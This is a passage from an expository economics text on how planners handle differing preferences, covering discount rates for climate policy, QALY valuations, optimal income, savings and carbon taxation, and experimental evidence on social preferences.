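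The choice of rate matters a great deal for climate policy, because the costs of cutting emissions come early and most of the benefits come late. In 2007 Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus published studies that used different rates. As Manski recounts, Stern recommended cutting emissions aggressively and rapidly, while Nordhaus recommended moderate and slow action. *Discounting Disentangled* gives Stern's central rate as 1.4 per cent and Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5 per cent. Stern chose his on ethical grounds, and Nordhaus based his on how people and markets behave. Preventing £1 billion of damage in a hundred years is worth about £247 million today at Stern's rate and about £11 million at Nordhaus's. Even raising the rate from 2.5 to 3 per cent cuts the estimated social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne, by a third, according to the Mercatus Center, an American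 think tank.

Suppose one person discounts at 1 per cent a year and another at 5 per cent, and both would value a benefit equally if it arrived today. A utilitarian planner who counts them equally should average the values they attach to the future benefit (their discount factors) rather than their discount rates. With continuous compounding, the factor for a benefit $t$ years away is $e^{-rt}$, where $r$ is the person's discount rate.

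| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Average factor | Rate that gives this average | Factor at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% | 0.741 |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.1% | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 0.002 |

After a hundred years the average discount factor is 0.187, almost four times the factor at the average rate of 3 per cent. The planner also can't use a single rate for all horizons, because the rate that matches the average factor falls towards 1 per cent as the horizon lengthens.

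Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied this reasoning to a survey of 2,160 economists, whom he had asked what rate to use for climate policy. Their answers ranged from -3 to 27 per cent, with a mean of about 4 per cent and a standard deviation of about 3. They roughly followed a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right-hand tail. If the mean is $\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, averaging the discount factors gives a rate at time $t$ of

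$$r(t) = \frac{\mu}{1 + t\sigma^2/\mu}$$

With those rounded figures, the rate starts at 4 per cent and falls to about 1.2 per cent after a century, even though each economist recommended a constant rate.

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that people with high discount rates put almost no weight on the distant future, so the people with low rates determine how to discount it. The paper calls this "a dictatorship of the patient", which is an exaggeration. In the table, the impatient person places almost no value on a benefit a hundred years away, but counting that person still halves the average discount factor, from 0.368 to 0.187, and so raises the rate from 1 to 1.7 per cent. If 99 people in a hundred discounted at 5 per cent and one at 1 per cent, the average factor would be about 0.010, and few projects with benefits a century away would be worth paying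 for.

Weitzman's respondents were also economists giving professional opinions, which may differ from the preferences of the people a policy affects. Researchers cannot ask people who have not been born, but Manski points out that researchers could ask the public how much weight to give future generations. In practice, he notes, they choose the discount rate themselves.

A later survey found less disagreement among experts. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked over 200 experts about the long-term discount rate and its components. The recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, with a mean of 2.27 per cent. But more than three-quarters of the experts were comfortable with 2 per cent, and over 90 per cent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. This makes 2 per cent a plausible compromise, although differences within that range matter over long periods.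 A benefit a hundred years away is worth about seven times as much at 1 per cent as at 3 per cent.

### Plans that a group may not keep

A falling discount rate can also make a group want to abandon its earlier plans. *Collective Dynamic Choice*, an early draft by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv (2011), gives the example of a couple who make decisions by adding their utilities. One multiplies utility by 0.5 for each day of delay, and the other by 0.8. On Monday they choose between 10 units of utility each on Tuesday and 15 each on Wednesday. Tuesday's option is worth $10(0.5 + 0.8) = 13$ and Wednesday's is worth $15(0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35$, so they decide to wait. On Tuesday, taking the 10 units each immediately is worth 20 and waiting is worth $15(0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5$, so they change their minds, though neither would have done so alone.

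The published paper, Jackson and Yariv (2015), proves that this problem is general. If people with different discount rates share a stream of consumption, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences will be time-inconsistent, unless it follows only one person's utility. The draft also reports laboratory experiments in which participants chose payments for other people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the participants favoured the present in this time-inconsistent way, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

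Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the proof assumes that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. A group can keep to its plans if it lets the weights on its members change. If person $i$ multiplies each further period by $\beta_i$ and starts with weight $w_i(0)$, the weight at time $\tau$ has to be

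$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\beta_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\beta_j^{\tau}}$$

In the couple's case, the patient partner's weight rises from 1/2 on Monday to 8/13 on Tuesday. The weighted value of waiting is then about 10.3, compared with 10 for taking the reward immediately, so they keep to the plan. But after ten days the impatient partner has less than 1 per cent of the weight.

Millner and Heal show that these changing weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility, including the part already past. The impatient partner may accept that if the couple want to be fair to each other over their whole lives. It is less persuasive for climate policy, where different people make the later decisions. A government in 2080 would have no obvious reason to discount its impatient citizens' wishes because of a calculation made before most of them were born. Millner and Heal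 think that keeping these weights constant may describe decisions across generations better.

In 2020 Millner proposed a way to reduce the disagreement itself. He considered planners who disagree about how to value the future but admit that they might change their minds. If they take that possibility into account, they can still disagree about the near future but all agree on the discount rate for the very distant future. The proposal depends on planners being open to one another's views, so it would not persuade someone who was certain that a single rate was right.

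### Average valuations of health

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in perfect health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually counts as something in between, though some people consider certain conditions worse than death. Ten years at 0.6 count as 6 QALYs, the same as six years in perfect health. Researchers find these values by asking members of the public to make hypothetical choices between states of health. A common system, EQ-5D, describes each state by five aspects of health, including pain and mobility.

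The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises Britain's National Health Service on what to fund, uses the mean of these valuations to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. Manski calls this a remarkable case of a real planner using utilitarian analysis based on evidence about preferences. He admires the attempt to measure how preferences vary, but thinks the QALY makes questionable assumptions about them. For example, a father with a ten-year-old daughter might prefer ten years at 0.6 to six years in perfect health because he wants to see her grow up, though both count as six QALYs. The scale also sets the difference between death and perfect health at 1 for everybody. This convention makes it possible to add QALYs across people, but no one has shown that the difference matters equally to everyone.

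If a health service must give a treatment to all patients or none, a utilitarian planner can use the mean benefit, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of patients. The mean is misleading when the service could treat only some patients. In an invented example, a drug stops a mild hand tremor for ten years and costs £20,000 per patient, and the health service will pay up to £25,000 per QALY. Most patients hardly mind the tremor, but a fifth do fine work with their hands and mind it a lot.

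| Patients | Gain per year | QALYs over ten years | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths, who hardly mind | 0.02 | 0.2 | £100,000 |
| One-fifth, who mind a lot | 0.17 | 1.7 | about £11,800 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.5 | £40,000 |

The service rejects the drug because it costs too much on the average valuation. But for the minority who mind a lot, it costs less than half of what the service is willing to pay. With 1,000 patients, treating only the 200 in that minority would cost £4 million and produce 340 QALYs, which the service values at £8.5 million. Treating everyone would cost £20 million and produce 500 QALYs, worth £12.5 million.

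Manski describes a related result about clinicians who try to do as much good as possible on average. If they can observe more about their patients, the best they can achieve never gets worse, because they can ignore the new information. The same holds for a planner who learns about patients' tastes, leaving aside the cost of finding out. But patients may not report their tastes honestly. If the drug is free, those who hardly mind the tremor have a reason to say that they mind a lot. The service could restrict the drug to people in certain jobs, but then it would miss a retired man who loves building model ships. Charging patients part of the cost would discourage those who hardly mind, but also those who mind a lot and can't afford to pay.

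## Taxing income, savings and goods when tastes differ

Rosa and Karl each earn £20,000 a year. Rosa works 2,000 hours at £10 an hour. Karl, who cares more about free time, works 1,000 hours at £20. Because their tastes differ, Mirrlees's planner can't infer their wages from their incomes. Extra support for people on £20,000 goes to both Rosa, who already works full time, and Karl, who could earn £40,000 by working the same hours.

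Even a planner who knew their wages would have to make a value judgement about which of them is worse off. Rosa has less free time, but she minds working less. Their choices don't settle the question, since multiplying Karl's utility by ten would not change anything he does. Asking them how satisfied they are doesn't settle it either. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018), in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness*, point out that a very ambitious person may report less satisfaction than a neighbour, even if both agree that the ambitious one has the better life.

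### How much difference tastes make

Lockwood and Weinzierl (2015), in *De Gustibus non est Taxandum*, put people like Rosa and Karl into a version of Mirrlees's model. Each person's utility is

$$u = c - \left(\frac{\ell}{\theta}\right)^{1+1/\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ is consumption, $\ell$ is work and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people's work responds to take-home pay. A person with a high $\theta$ cares more about consumption relative to leisure. Since income $y$ is the wage $w$ multiplied by $\ell$, this is the same as

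$$u = c - \left(\frac{y}{w\theta}\right)^{1+1/\varepsilon}$$

The wage $w$ and the taste $\theta$ appear only as the product $w\theta$. If Rosa's wage is half Karl's and her $\theta$ is twice his, they have the same product, so they earn the same income under any tax and a planner who sees only incomes cannot tell them apart.

Differences in taste therefore affect the best tax only if the planner cares why people earn what they do. A planner who treats Karl's love of leisure as equivalent to a low wage can assume everyone has the same preferences. Lockwood and Weinzierl assume instead that society wants to compensate people for low ability but not for their tastes. Their planner gives each person a weight of $w^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures inequality aversion. If $\eta$ is 1, a pound for Rosa counts twice as much as a pound for Karl. The planner can't direct money to Rosa alone, so everyone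 on £20,000 gets the average weight of people at that income.

Critics of redistribution, including Milton Friedman, have argued that some income inequality only reflects different choices between money and leisure. Lockwood and Weinzierl show that this argument depends on how tastes differ between high and low earners. If high earners tend to care more about consumption, they are less able than their incomes suggest, and the best tax system has lower marginal rates and smaller payments to people with no income. If high earners tend to care less about consumption, they are more able than their incomes suggest, and the planner should redistribute more.

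To measure the size of the effect, Lockwood and Weinzierl use a number that is roughly the share of income variation due to tastes:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{cov}(\ln \theta, \ln n)}{\text{var}(\ln n)}, \quad n = w\theta$$

If ability and tastes follow lognormal distributions, $\beta$ affects the best tax only by multiplying $\eta$ by $1-\beta$. So a planner with an $\eta$ of 1 who thinks a quarter of the variation comes from tastes should set the same taxes as a planner with an $\eta$ of 0.75 who thinks none of it does. If all the variation came from tastes, the best tax rate would be zero.

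They fitted this model to American incomes in 2011, with $\eta$ at 1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.33.

| | Effect of raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.25 |
|---|---|
| Marginal tax rate at $50,000 | 5.6 percentage points lower |
| Marginal tax rate at $500,000 | 2.5 percentage points lower |
| Yearly transfer to someone at the 10th percentile of income | $2,181 lower, at $27,536 |
| Yearly tax on someone at the 99th percentile | $9,649 lower, at $134,601 |

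The transfer to the poor falls by about 7 per cent, so on these assumptions the planner still redistributes a great deal. But the 0.25 was chosen for illustration rather than estimated. Lockwood and Weinzierl also compared 13 rich countries, using a survey that asked people how much they resembled someone who thinks it important to be rich. Countries where this attitude was more closely tied to income redistributed somewhat less. The relationship was weak, and low taxes might encourage the attitude instead of resulting from it. The survey is also better for comparing $\beta$ between countries than for measuring its level in any one of them, and a government would need to know the level to set a tax.

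### Compensating people for low ability but not for their tastes

Fleurbaey and Maniquet think weighting utilities is a poor way to express ideas of fairness. In Lockwood and Weinzierl's model, utility rises pound for pound with consumption. If the planner took £1,000 from one person and gave it to another with the same wage, the weighted total would not change, so the planner is indifferent between treating the two alike and treating them differently.

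Fleurbaey and Maniquet start instead from the principles that people with the same tastes should end up equally well off, whatever their wages, and that people with the same wage should get the same transfer, whatever their tastes. They cite surveys in which many respondents supported this combination, though a few wanted to widen even inequalities due to innate talent.

A planner can't fully satisfy both principles. Suppose some people always work 2,000 hours and others always work 1,000, and each group includes people on £10 an hour and people on £20. To be as well off as the high-paid in their group, the low-paid need £20,000 more in transfers if they work 2,000 hours, but only £10,000 more if they work 1,000. But if everyone with the same wage gets the same transfer, the difference in transfers between the low-paid and the high-paid has to be the same in both groups.

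One of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's solutions gives priority to compensating for low wages. For each person, they find the lump sum that would leave that person exactly as well off as now if they could also work as much as they liked, untaxed, at a reference wage. This puts everyone on a common scale in pounds while respecting each person's own preferences between work and consumption. The planner then makes the lowest of these lump sums as high as possible.

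Suppose the reference wage is the lowest wage anyone earns, £10 an hour, and that a full-time worker on that wage earns £20,000 a year. The government pays £9,000 a year to someone who earns nothing, and 30p less for each pound earned. A full-time worker on the lowest wage therefore receives a payment of £3,000. She could have had a larger payment by earning less but chose not to, so she would still work full time if the payment were £3,000 at every income. Her lump sum is therefore £3,000. Everyone else on her wage can get at least £3,000 whatever they choose to earn, so their lump sums can't be lower. Better-paid people can earn the same incomes in less time, so they are better off than she is.

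Now suppose the government pays £3,000 to everyone who earns up to £20,000. The lowest lump sum is still £3,000, but the government spends less. People who earn more than £20,000 have no reason to earn less, because lower incomes have become less attractive. If the saving is enough to give everyone an extra £1,000, the payment rises to £4,000 and the worst-off gain. The government could make the same improvement whenever the payment varies across low incomes. The best scheme therefore pays all low earners the same amount, so the marginal tax rate is zero up to £20,000.

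Above £20,000, the planner taxes people only to raise as much as possible for that payment. If extra unearned income doesn't change how much people work, the marginal tax rate $T'(y)$ satisfies

$$\frac{T'(y)}{1-T'(y)} = \frac{1-F(y)}{\varepsilon(y)\, y f(y)}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of people who earn no more than $y$, $f(y)$ is the density of people at that income, and $\varepsilon(y)$ measures how strongly their earnings respond to tax.

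In this example, full-time workers on the lowest wage gain £1,000 and people who earn nothing lose £5,000. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006) used a different criterion that favours the working poor even more, and under it the largest subsidies go to people who work full time on the lowest wage. Someone who judged by consumption alone would object to both schemes, because people without earnings have the least to live on.

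This dispute depends largely on the reference wage. Under the original scheme, the full-time worker has £23,000. At a reference wage of £10 she would earn £20,000, so her lump sum is £3,000. Someone who would not work at any wage has £9,000, all of which is his lump sum, so she is worse off than he is. But if the reference wage were £5 and she still worked full time, her lump sum would be £13,000, and he would be worse off. Choosing a reference wage therefore means choosing whose tastes to favour. According to Fleurbaey and Maniquet, this kind of measure counts the American welfare reform of 1996 as an improvement only if the reference wage is high enough.

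### When tastes come from disadvantage

A man who grew up in a town where the main factory had closed may see little point in working long hours. If the government compensates people for low wages but not for their tastes, it treats his attitude as a free choice, although he didn't choose where he grew up.

The economist John Roemer deals with this by comparing people only with others from the same background. Suppose the children of less educated parents tend to earn less. A man who earns more than 70 per cent of that group counts as having made the same effort as a man who earns more than 70 per cent of graduates' children, even if one works fewer hours than the other. Under Roemer's method, society should then try to close the gap between their incomes. The method requires an outcome that can be compared between people, such as income. But a government that aims at higher incomes may push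 people to work more than they would like.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet do not assume a common outcome of this kind. They argue that an upbringing can't be a handicap in satisfying the preferences it produced. To count it as a harm, the planner would have to work out what the man would have wanted if he had grown up elsewhere, and judge his life by those preferences instead of his own. Most economists who work on fair taxation have been reluctant to do this. Refusing to do it protects people from officials who think they know better, but it also leaves the man uncompensated for the effects of his upbringing on his tastes.

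They have a better answer when an apparent taste has another cause. Someone with chronic back pain may work few hours because working hurts, and the planner can treat poor health as a disadvantage and compensate for it. Similarly, people who can get only low-paid work may avoid it because the jobs are bad. Fleurbaey and Maniquet suggest this as a reason to choose a low reference wage, which is more generous to people who avoid work. This remedy is crude because it is equally generous to people who avoid pleasant jobs.

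### Why an income tax might be enough

Governments tax savings and goods as well as earnings, often to make the rich pay more. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved that under certain conditions this is a mistake. Suppose everyone's utility has the form

$$U[v(x_1, \dots, x_m), \ell]$$

where $x_1$ to $x_m$ are amounts of different goods and $\ell$ is work. The function $v$ is the same for everyone, so people with the same amount to spend buy the same things, however much they work. The Atkinson-Stiglitz theorem says that a government with the best possible income tax should not also tax some goods more heavily than others in order to redistribute. Saving is a way of buying future consumption, so the theorem also rules out a separate tax on savings.

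In *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025) explain the theorem by combining two tax changes that cancel out. Suppose people who earn £40,000 spend £200 a year on opera tickets, and people who earn £60,000 spend £1,000. The government introduces a 10 per cent tax on tickets, which costs the lower earners £20 each and the higher earners £100. It also cuts income tax by £20 at £40,000 and by £100 at £60,000, so everyone can still afford what they bought before.

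Ines earns £40,000 and is considering a job that pays £60,000. If everyone has the same tastes, she would spend £1,000 on opera in the new job, and the cut in income tax would exactly cover her opera tax, so the job would be as attractive as before. The opera tax therefore achieves no redistribution that the income tax couldn't achieve alone, and it discourages people from buying tickets they would otherwise want.

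This argument assumes that Ines would buy what people on £60,000 already buy. If she cares less about opera than they do, she might spend only £400 on it in the new job. She would then pay £40 in opera tax and £100 less in income tax, so the job would be worth £60 more to her than before. By taxing opera, the government can take money from high earners while discouraging work less than it would with income tax. Emmanuel Saez showed in 2002 that a small tax on a good is worthwhile if high earners have a stronger taste for it, meaning that they would buy more of it than low earners even with the same income. If low earners have the stronger taste, the government should subsidise the good.

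The theorem also holds for some populations whose members have different tastes, as Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*. For example, if opera lovers were equally common among people of high and low ability, the government could learn nothing about what someone could earn from their taste for opera.

### Taxing savings

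To apply Saez's idea, a government needs to know how much of high earners' extra saving comes from their tastes and how much from having more money. Ferey, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2024), in *Sufficient Statistics for Nonlinear Tax Systems with General Across-Income Heterogeneity*, separate the two by comparing how savings vary between people on different incomes with how much one person's savings rise when their income does. In the opera example, people spend 4p more for each extra pound of income when compared with one another, but Ines would spend only 1p more if her own income rose by a pound, so the other 3p comes from differences in taste. If the two figures are equal, the Atkinson-Stiglitz theorem applies.

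Craig and colleagues use the same method for goods. With savings in place of goods, and no harm to third parties, their formula for the best marginal tax rate $\tau$ on savings at income $z$ is

$$\frac{\tau(z)}{1+\tau(z)} = \frac{\eta_s(z)}{\zeta(z)} \cdot \frac{1-H(z)}{z\,h(z)} \cdot [1-\bar g(z)]$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the percentage by which savings rise for each 1 per cent rise in income because higher earners are different people, and $\zeta$ measures how strongly savings respond to the tax. $H(z)$ is the share of people who earn no more than $z$, and $h(z)$ is the density of people at that income. The term $\bar g(z)$ is the average social value of a pound to people who earn more than $z$, compared with a pound of public revenue.

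As an invented example, suppose people who earn 10 per cent more save 15 per cent more, but a 10 per cent rise in earnings would lead any one person to save only 12 per cent more. Then $\eta_s$ is 0.3. If $\zeta$ is 1, $\bar g$ is 0.4 and the middle fraction is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.09 and the best tax is about 10 per cent of each extra pound saved. In a 2021 version of their paper, Ferey and colleagues applied their formulas to a model of the American economy and found that the best savings tax is positive and progressive.

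The planner can use the formula without knowing why high earners save more. They may be more patient, but they may also have inherited money, earn higher returns or disguise some of their earnings as investment income. But the reason matters for fairness. Economists have pointed out that if tall people earn more on average, a utilitarian planner should tax height, although this would hurt tall people with low wages. A savings tax has a similar problem if high earners save more because they are patient. A thrifty cleaner would pay more than a colleague on the same wage who spends everything, only because thrift is more common among the well-paid. Someone who thinks that people with the same wage should pay the same tax could reasonably object. The objection is weaker if the extra savings come from inheritances.

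### A carbon tax

The poorest American households spend about 11 per cent of their budgets on petrol, electricity, natural gas and heating fuel, while the richest spend about 5 per cent. A carbon tax therefore takes a larger share of a poor household's budget, and many people oppose it for this reason. The standard rule, which goes back to Pigou, is that the tax should equal the damage the emissions do to others. Louis Kaplow showed in 2012, by the same argument as for the opera tax, that this rule still holds when the government cares about inequality, provided that people have the same tastes and these don't depend on how much they work.

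So a government can't decide whether to lower the tax just by looking at how much the poor spend on fuel. It also needs to know whether they would spend differently if they had more money. Craig and colleagues compared the spending of nearly 47,000 households with different incomes. They also asked 1,448 people how they would spend a permanent $1,000 increase in household income. The answers closely matched the differences between households, which suggests that people who became richer would buy about as much fuel as richer people do now. Differences in taste, which here include habits and constraints such as living far from work, explained very little of how spending varied with income.

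Craig and colleagues assumed that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, or about 40 cents for each dollar spent on these goods. The best flat tax was only 0.2 cents below this. If the tax could vary with income, the best rate would be about 38.5 cents for households with incomes around $100,000 and 43 cents for those near $250,000. The survey used hypothetical questions and left out people over 54, whose heating and driving may differ. But the best flat tax stayed close to 40 cents under different assumptions about how strongly people respond to taxes.

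This result depends on the government also adjusting the income tax. If it introduced the carbon tax alone, many poor households would lose, as they would from a road that passes Kaldor's test if nobody compensated them. An income tax also cannot compensate a woman who drives forty miles to work without giving as much to a neighbour on the same income who walks. Craig and colleagues assume that people who use more fuel have, on average, no greater claim to help than others with the same income. If heavy users tend to be worse off in other ways, for example because they are ill and need to keep their homes warm, the best carbon tax would be lower.

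## What people care about beyond their own outcome

Economists who let tastes differ in their tax models usually still assume that each person cares only about their own consumption and work. Experiments give good reason to doubt this. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) review the research and conclude that a large majority of people have other-regarding preferences of some kind. A planner needs to know which kind, because an altruist and an envious person may want opposite policies.

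### Five kinds of concern

Suppose Helen has a neighbour called Owen. If she is a pure altruist, she wants Owen to be better off by his own judgement. If she is a paternalistic altruist, she cares about one particular good he enjoys, such as safety. If she is averse to inequality, she dislikes an income gap between them, whoever earns more. If she cares about status, she wants her income to compare well with his. If she is spiteful, she wants him to be worse off, whether or not this changes how they compare.

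The table shows how four events in Owen's life would affect Helen's utility if nothing in her own life changed. Owen spends any extra money on a holiday.

| Helen's concern | Owen earns £20,000 and gets £1,000 more | Owen earns £50,000 and gets £1,000 more | Owen has a bad toothache | Owen swaps his smoke alarm for a concert ticket he would rather have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | Rises | Rises | Falls | Rises |
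| Paternalistic altruism (safety) | No change | No change | No change | Falls |
| Inequality aversion (income) | Rises | Falls | No change | No change |
| Status (income) | Falls | Falls | No change | No change |
| Spite | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls |

The first event separates most of the pairs. The second separates pure altruism from inequality aversion, and the toothache separates spite from concern for status.

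### Two weights and two games

In most experiments people divide money. For two people, Fehr and Charness use a formula with one weight on the other person's payoff when behind and another when ahead:

$$U_i = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\pi_i + \alpha\pi_j & \text{if } \pi_i < \pi_j \\ (1-\beta)\pi_i + \beta\pi_j & \text{if } \pi_i \ge \pi_j \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the person's own payoff and $\pi_j$ is the other person's.

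| Type | Weight when behind, $\alpha$ | Weight when ahead, $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Zero | Zero |
| Altruistic | Positive | Positive |
| Inequality averse | Negative | Positive |
| Spiteful | Negative | Negative |

Spite and concern for status would both give two negative weights, so the formula can't distinguish between them. It also leaves out paternalistic altruism, because it treats all of the other person's money alike.

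In a dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money, here £10, with an anonymous stranger who has no say. If $\beta$ is 0.3, keeping everything is worth 7 to the dictator, giving £2 is worth $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.2$, and giving £5 is worth 5, so she keeps everything. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the three options are worth 4, 4.4 and 5, so she gives half. With this formula, a dictator gives half if $\beta$ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below.

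In experiments, dictators typically give about 20 per cent on average. If 40 per cent of them gave half and the rest gave nothing, the average would be the same. In a 2022 review of earlier estimates, Nunnari and Pozzi put the average $\beta$ in dictator games at 0.39, and a person with that weight would give nothing. So, as with discount rates, the behaviour of a person with average preferences can be a poor predictor of what a population does. Some dictators give amounts between nothing and half, which economists can explain with a curved version of the formula.

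In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can accept or reject it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers £2 out of £10. Accepting is worth $(1-\alpha) \times 2 + \alpha \times 8 = 2 + 6\alpha$ to the responder, and rejecting is worth zero. If $\alpha$ is −0.5, accepting is worth −1, so she gives up £2 to stop the proposer from getting £8. The same woman might have a $\beta$ of 0.6 and give away half of her money as a dictator. Neither simple altruism nor simple spite can explain both choices.

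In ultimatum games, proposers offer about 40 per cent of the money on average. This is weaker evidence of generosity than dictator games provide, because a selfish proposer who expects responders to reject low offers will also make a decent offer. But it shows how some people's concern for fairness can affect the behaviour of selfish people. Fehr and Wu (2026) argue that fairness concerns can change incentives in markets, politics and organisations even when only some people hold them.

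Payoffs don't explain everything responders do. In one experiment, 44 per cent of responders rejected a division of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves when the proposer could have offered 5 each. When the proposer had no alternative, only 18 per cent rejected it. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so some responders must have cared about what the proposer could have done instead.

### Comparing oneself with each person or with the average

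With more than two people, economists have to decide whom a person compares herself with. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that she compares herself with each of the others separately:

$$U_i = \pi_i - \frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(\pi_j - \pi_i, 0) - \frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(\pi_i - \pi_j, 0)$$

The term $a$ measures her dislike of being behind and $b$ her dislike of being ahead. For two people, this is the earlier formula with $a = -\alpha$ and $b = \beta$. In 2000 Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed that she cares only about her own payoff and her share of the total. For a given payoff, she is happiest when her share is $1/n$, so that she has exactly the average payoff.

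Suppose Helen and two colleagues each earn £30,000. One colleague's pay then rises to £45,000 and the other's falls to £15,000. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, with $a$ at 0.4 and $b$ at 0.3, Helen's utility falls to

$$30{,}000 - \tfrac{0.4}{2} \times 15{,}000 - \tfrac{0.3}{2} \times 15{,}000 = 24{,}750$$

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the middle earner would give up as much as £5,250 to restore equal pay. In the Bolton-Ockenfels model, she doesn't mind the change at all because she still earns the average. Government redistribution from rich to poor would therefore benefit a middle earner with Fehr-Schmidt preferences even if her own income stayed the same, but not one with Bolton-Ockenfels preferences.

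Some experiments support neither model. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found that half of the students in one task chose 375 for themselves and 750 for another person over 400 each, so they gave up part of their own payoff and ended up with less than the other person. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel had about 380 economics and business students choose between ways of dividing money among three people, with the chooser's own payoff fixed. The students cared about the total and about the worst-off person, but a dislike of inequality as such played no significant part.

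Later work suggests that economics students are unusual. When Fehr, Schmidt and Michael Naef compared groups, most economics and business students put total payoff ahead of equality, while other students and junior bank employees mostly preferred equality.

### How common each type is

Researchers identify a person's type by asking them to choose many times between an equal division and an unequal one, with the person sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. The cost of helping or hurting the other person varies. Some researchers then classify each participant by the signs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Others use an algorithm that groups participants who choose alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Fehr and Charness collect results for broad population samples, all from anonymous choices with real money.

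| Sample | Method | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 885 people | Signs | 47.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Germany, 2,794 people | Signs | 13.4% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| United States, 1,000 people | Signs | 27.5% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| Denmark, 3,691 people | Grouping | 30.2% | 37.3% | No separate group | 32.5% |
| Switzerland, 816 people (2017) | Grouping | 34.4% | 50.8% | No separate group | 14.8% |
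| Switzerland, 916 people (2020) | Grouping | 30.5% | 45.5% | No separate group | 24.0% |

The people whom the grouping method classes as selfish are "predominantly" selfish, and may still help others when it costs little. The few spiteful people don't form a separate group, so the algorithm puts them with the selfish or the inequality averse. This may partly explain why the two Danish samples look so different. In student samples, between 29 and 58 per cent of participants were selfish, far more than in the broad samples that researchers classified by signs.

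These shares show how many people care about others, but not how much. A woman who would give up £1 so that a stranger could gain £14 may count as an altruist, but she might still oppose a tax that costs her £500.

Estimates of the weights depend on the game. In Nunnari and Pozzi's review of 297 estimates from 41 articles, the averages are −0.43 for $\alpha$ and 0.34 for $\beta$. They are −0.27 and 0.39 in dictator games alone, and −0.73 and 0.21 in strategic games, where each player's payoff depends on what the other does. Some of the apparent envy may therefore be annoyance with an opponent. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which varied payoffs more widely and separated altruism from dislike of inequality, found an average dislike of being ahead of 0.26 and of being behind of only 0.015. It attributes the difference from most earlier results to earlier studies' narrow ranges of payoffs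 and to formulas that left out altruism.

### Whether behaviour in the laboratory is a guide to anything else

Experimenters make these games anonymous so that nobody can hope for a favour in return or a better reputation. Small stakes don't seem to explain the results, since people have also behaved generously or punished unfairness with as much as $10,000 at stake. A wish to impress the experimenter doesn't seem to explain them either, because hiding people's choices from the experimenter too makes little difference.

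A wish to think well of oneself is harder to rule out. A man who crosses the street to avoid a beggar may want to avoid feeling mean, or he may find it painful to see someone in need. If the government ends the beggar's poverty, the man gains if the beggar's suffering pained him, but may gain nothing if he was protecting his self-image. Researchers often can't distinguish the two motives using money games.

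Anonymity also means people are dealing with strangers. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries and found that altruism depends on the relationship between the giver and the recipient. The weight someone gives a stranger's outcome in an experiment may be quite different from the weight they give a cousin's or a fellow citizen's.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with a concern for fairness comes from experiments that add competition. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, they accept very unequal divisions and the proposer keeps most of the money. Fehr and Charness explain why responders may accept such offers even if they still dislike unfairness. Suppose a proposer offers 3 per cent of the money to whichever of two responders accepts. If each expects the other to accept, rejecting the offer can't prevent the unfair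 result, so even someone who strongly dislikes inequality may as well take the 3 per cent.

### Merit and luck

In a standard dictator game nobody has earned the money, so an equal division is an obvious standard of fairness. Incomes are different, because people think that some have earned more than others. Alexander Cappelen and others therefore proposed in 2007 that people compare what they get with what they think is their fair share:

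$$U_i = y_i - \gamma_i\frac{(y_i - F_i)^2}{2X}$$

Here $y_i$ is the person's own income, $X$ is the total, $F_i$ is the amount the person thinks they deserve, and $\gamma_i$ measures how much they care about fairness. Suppose two dictators each divide £10 and both have a $\gamma$ of 5. Each does best by taking £2 more than they think is fair. The first thinks £5 is fair, so she takes £7. The second did most of the work and thinks £8 is fair, so he takes all £10, which makes him look selfish even though he cares about fairness as much as she does.

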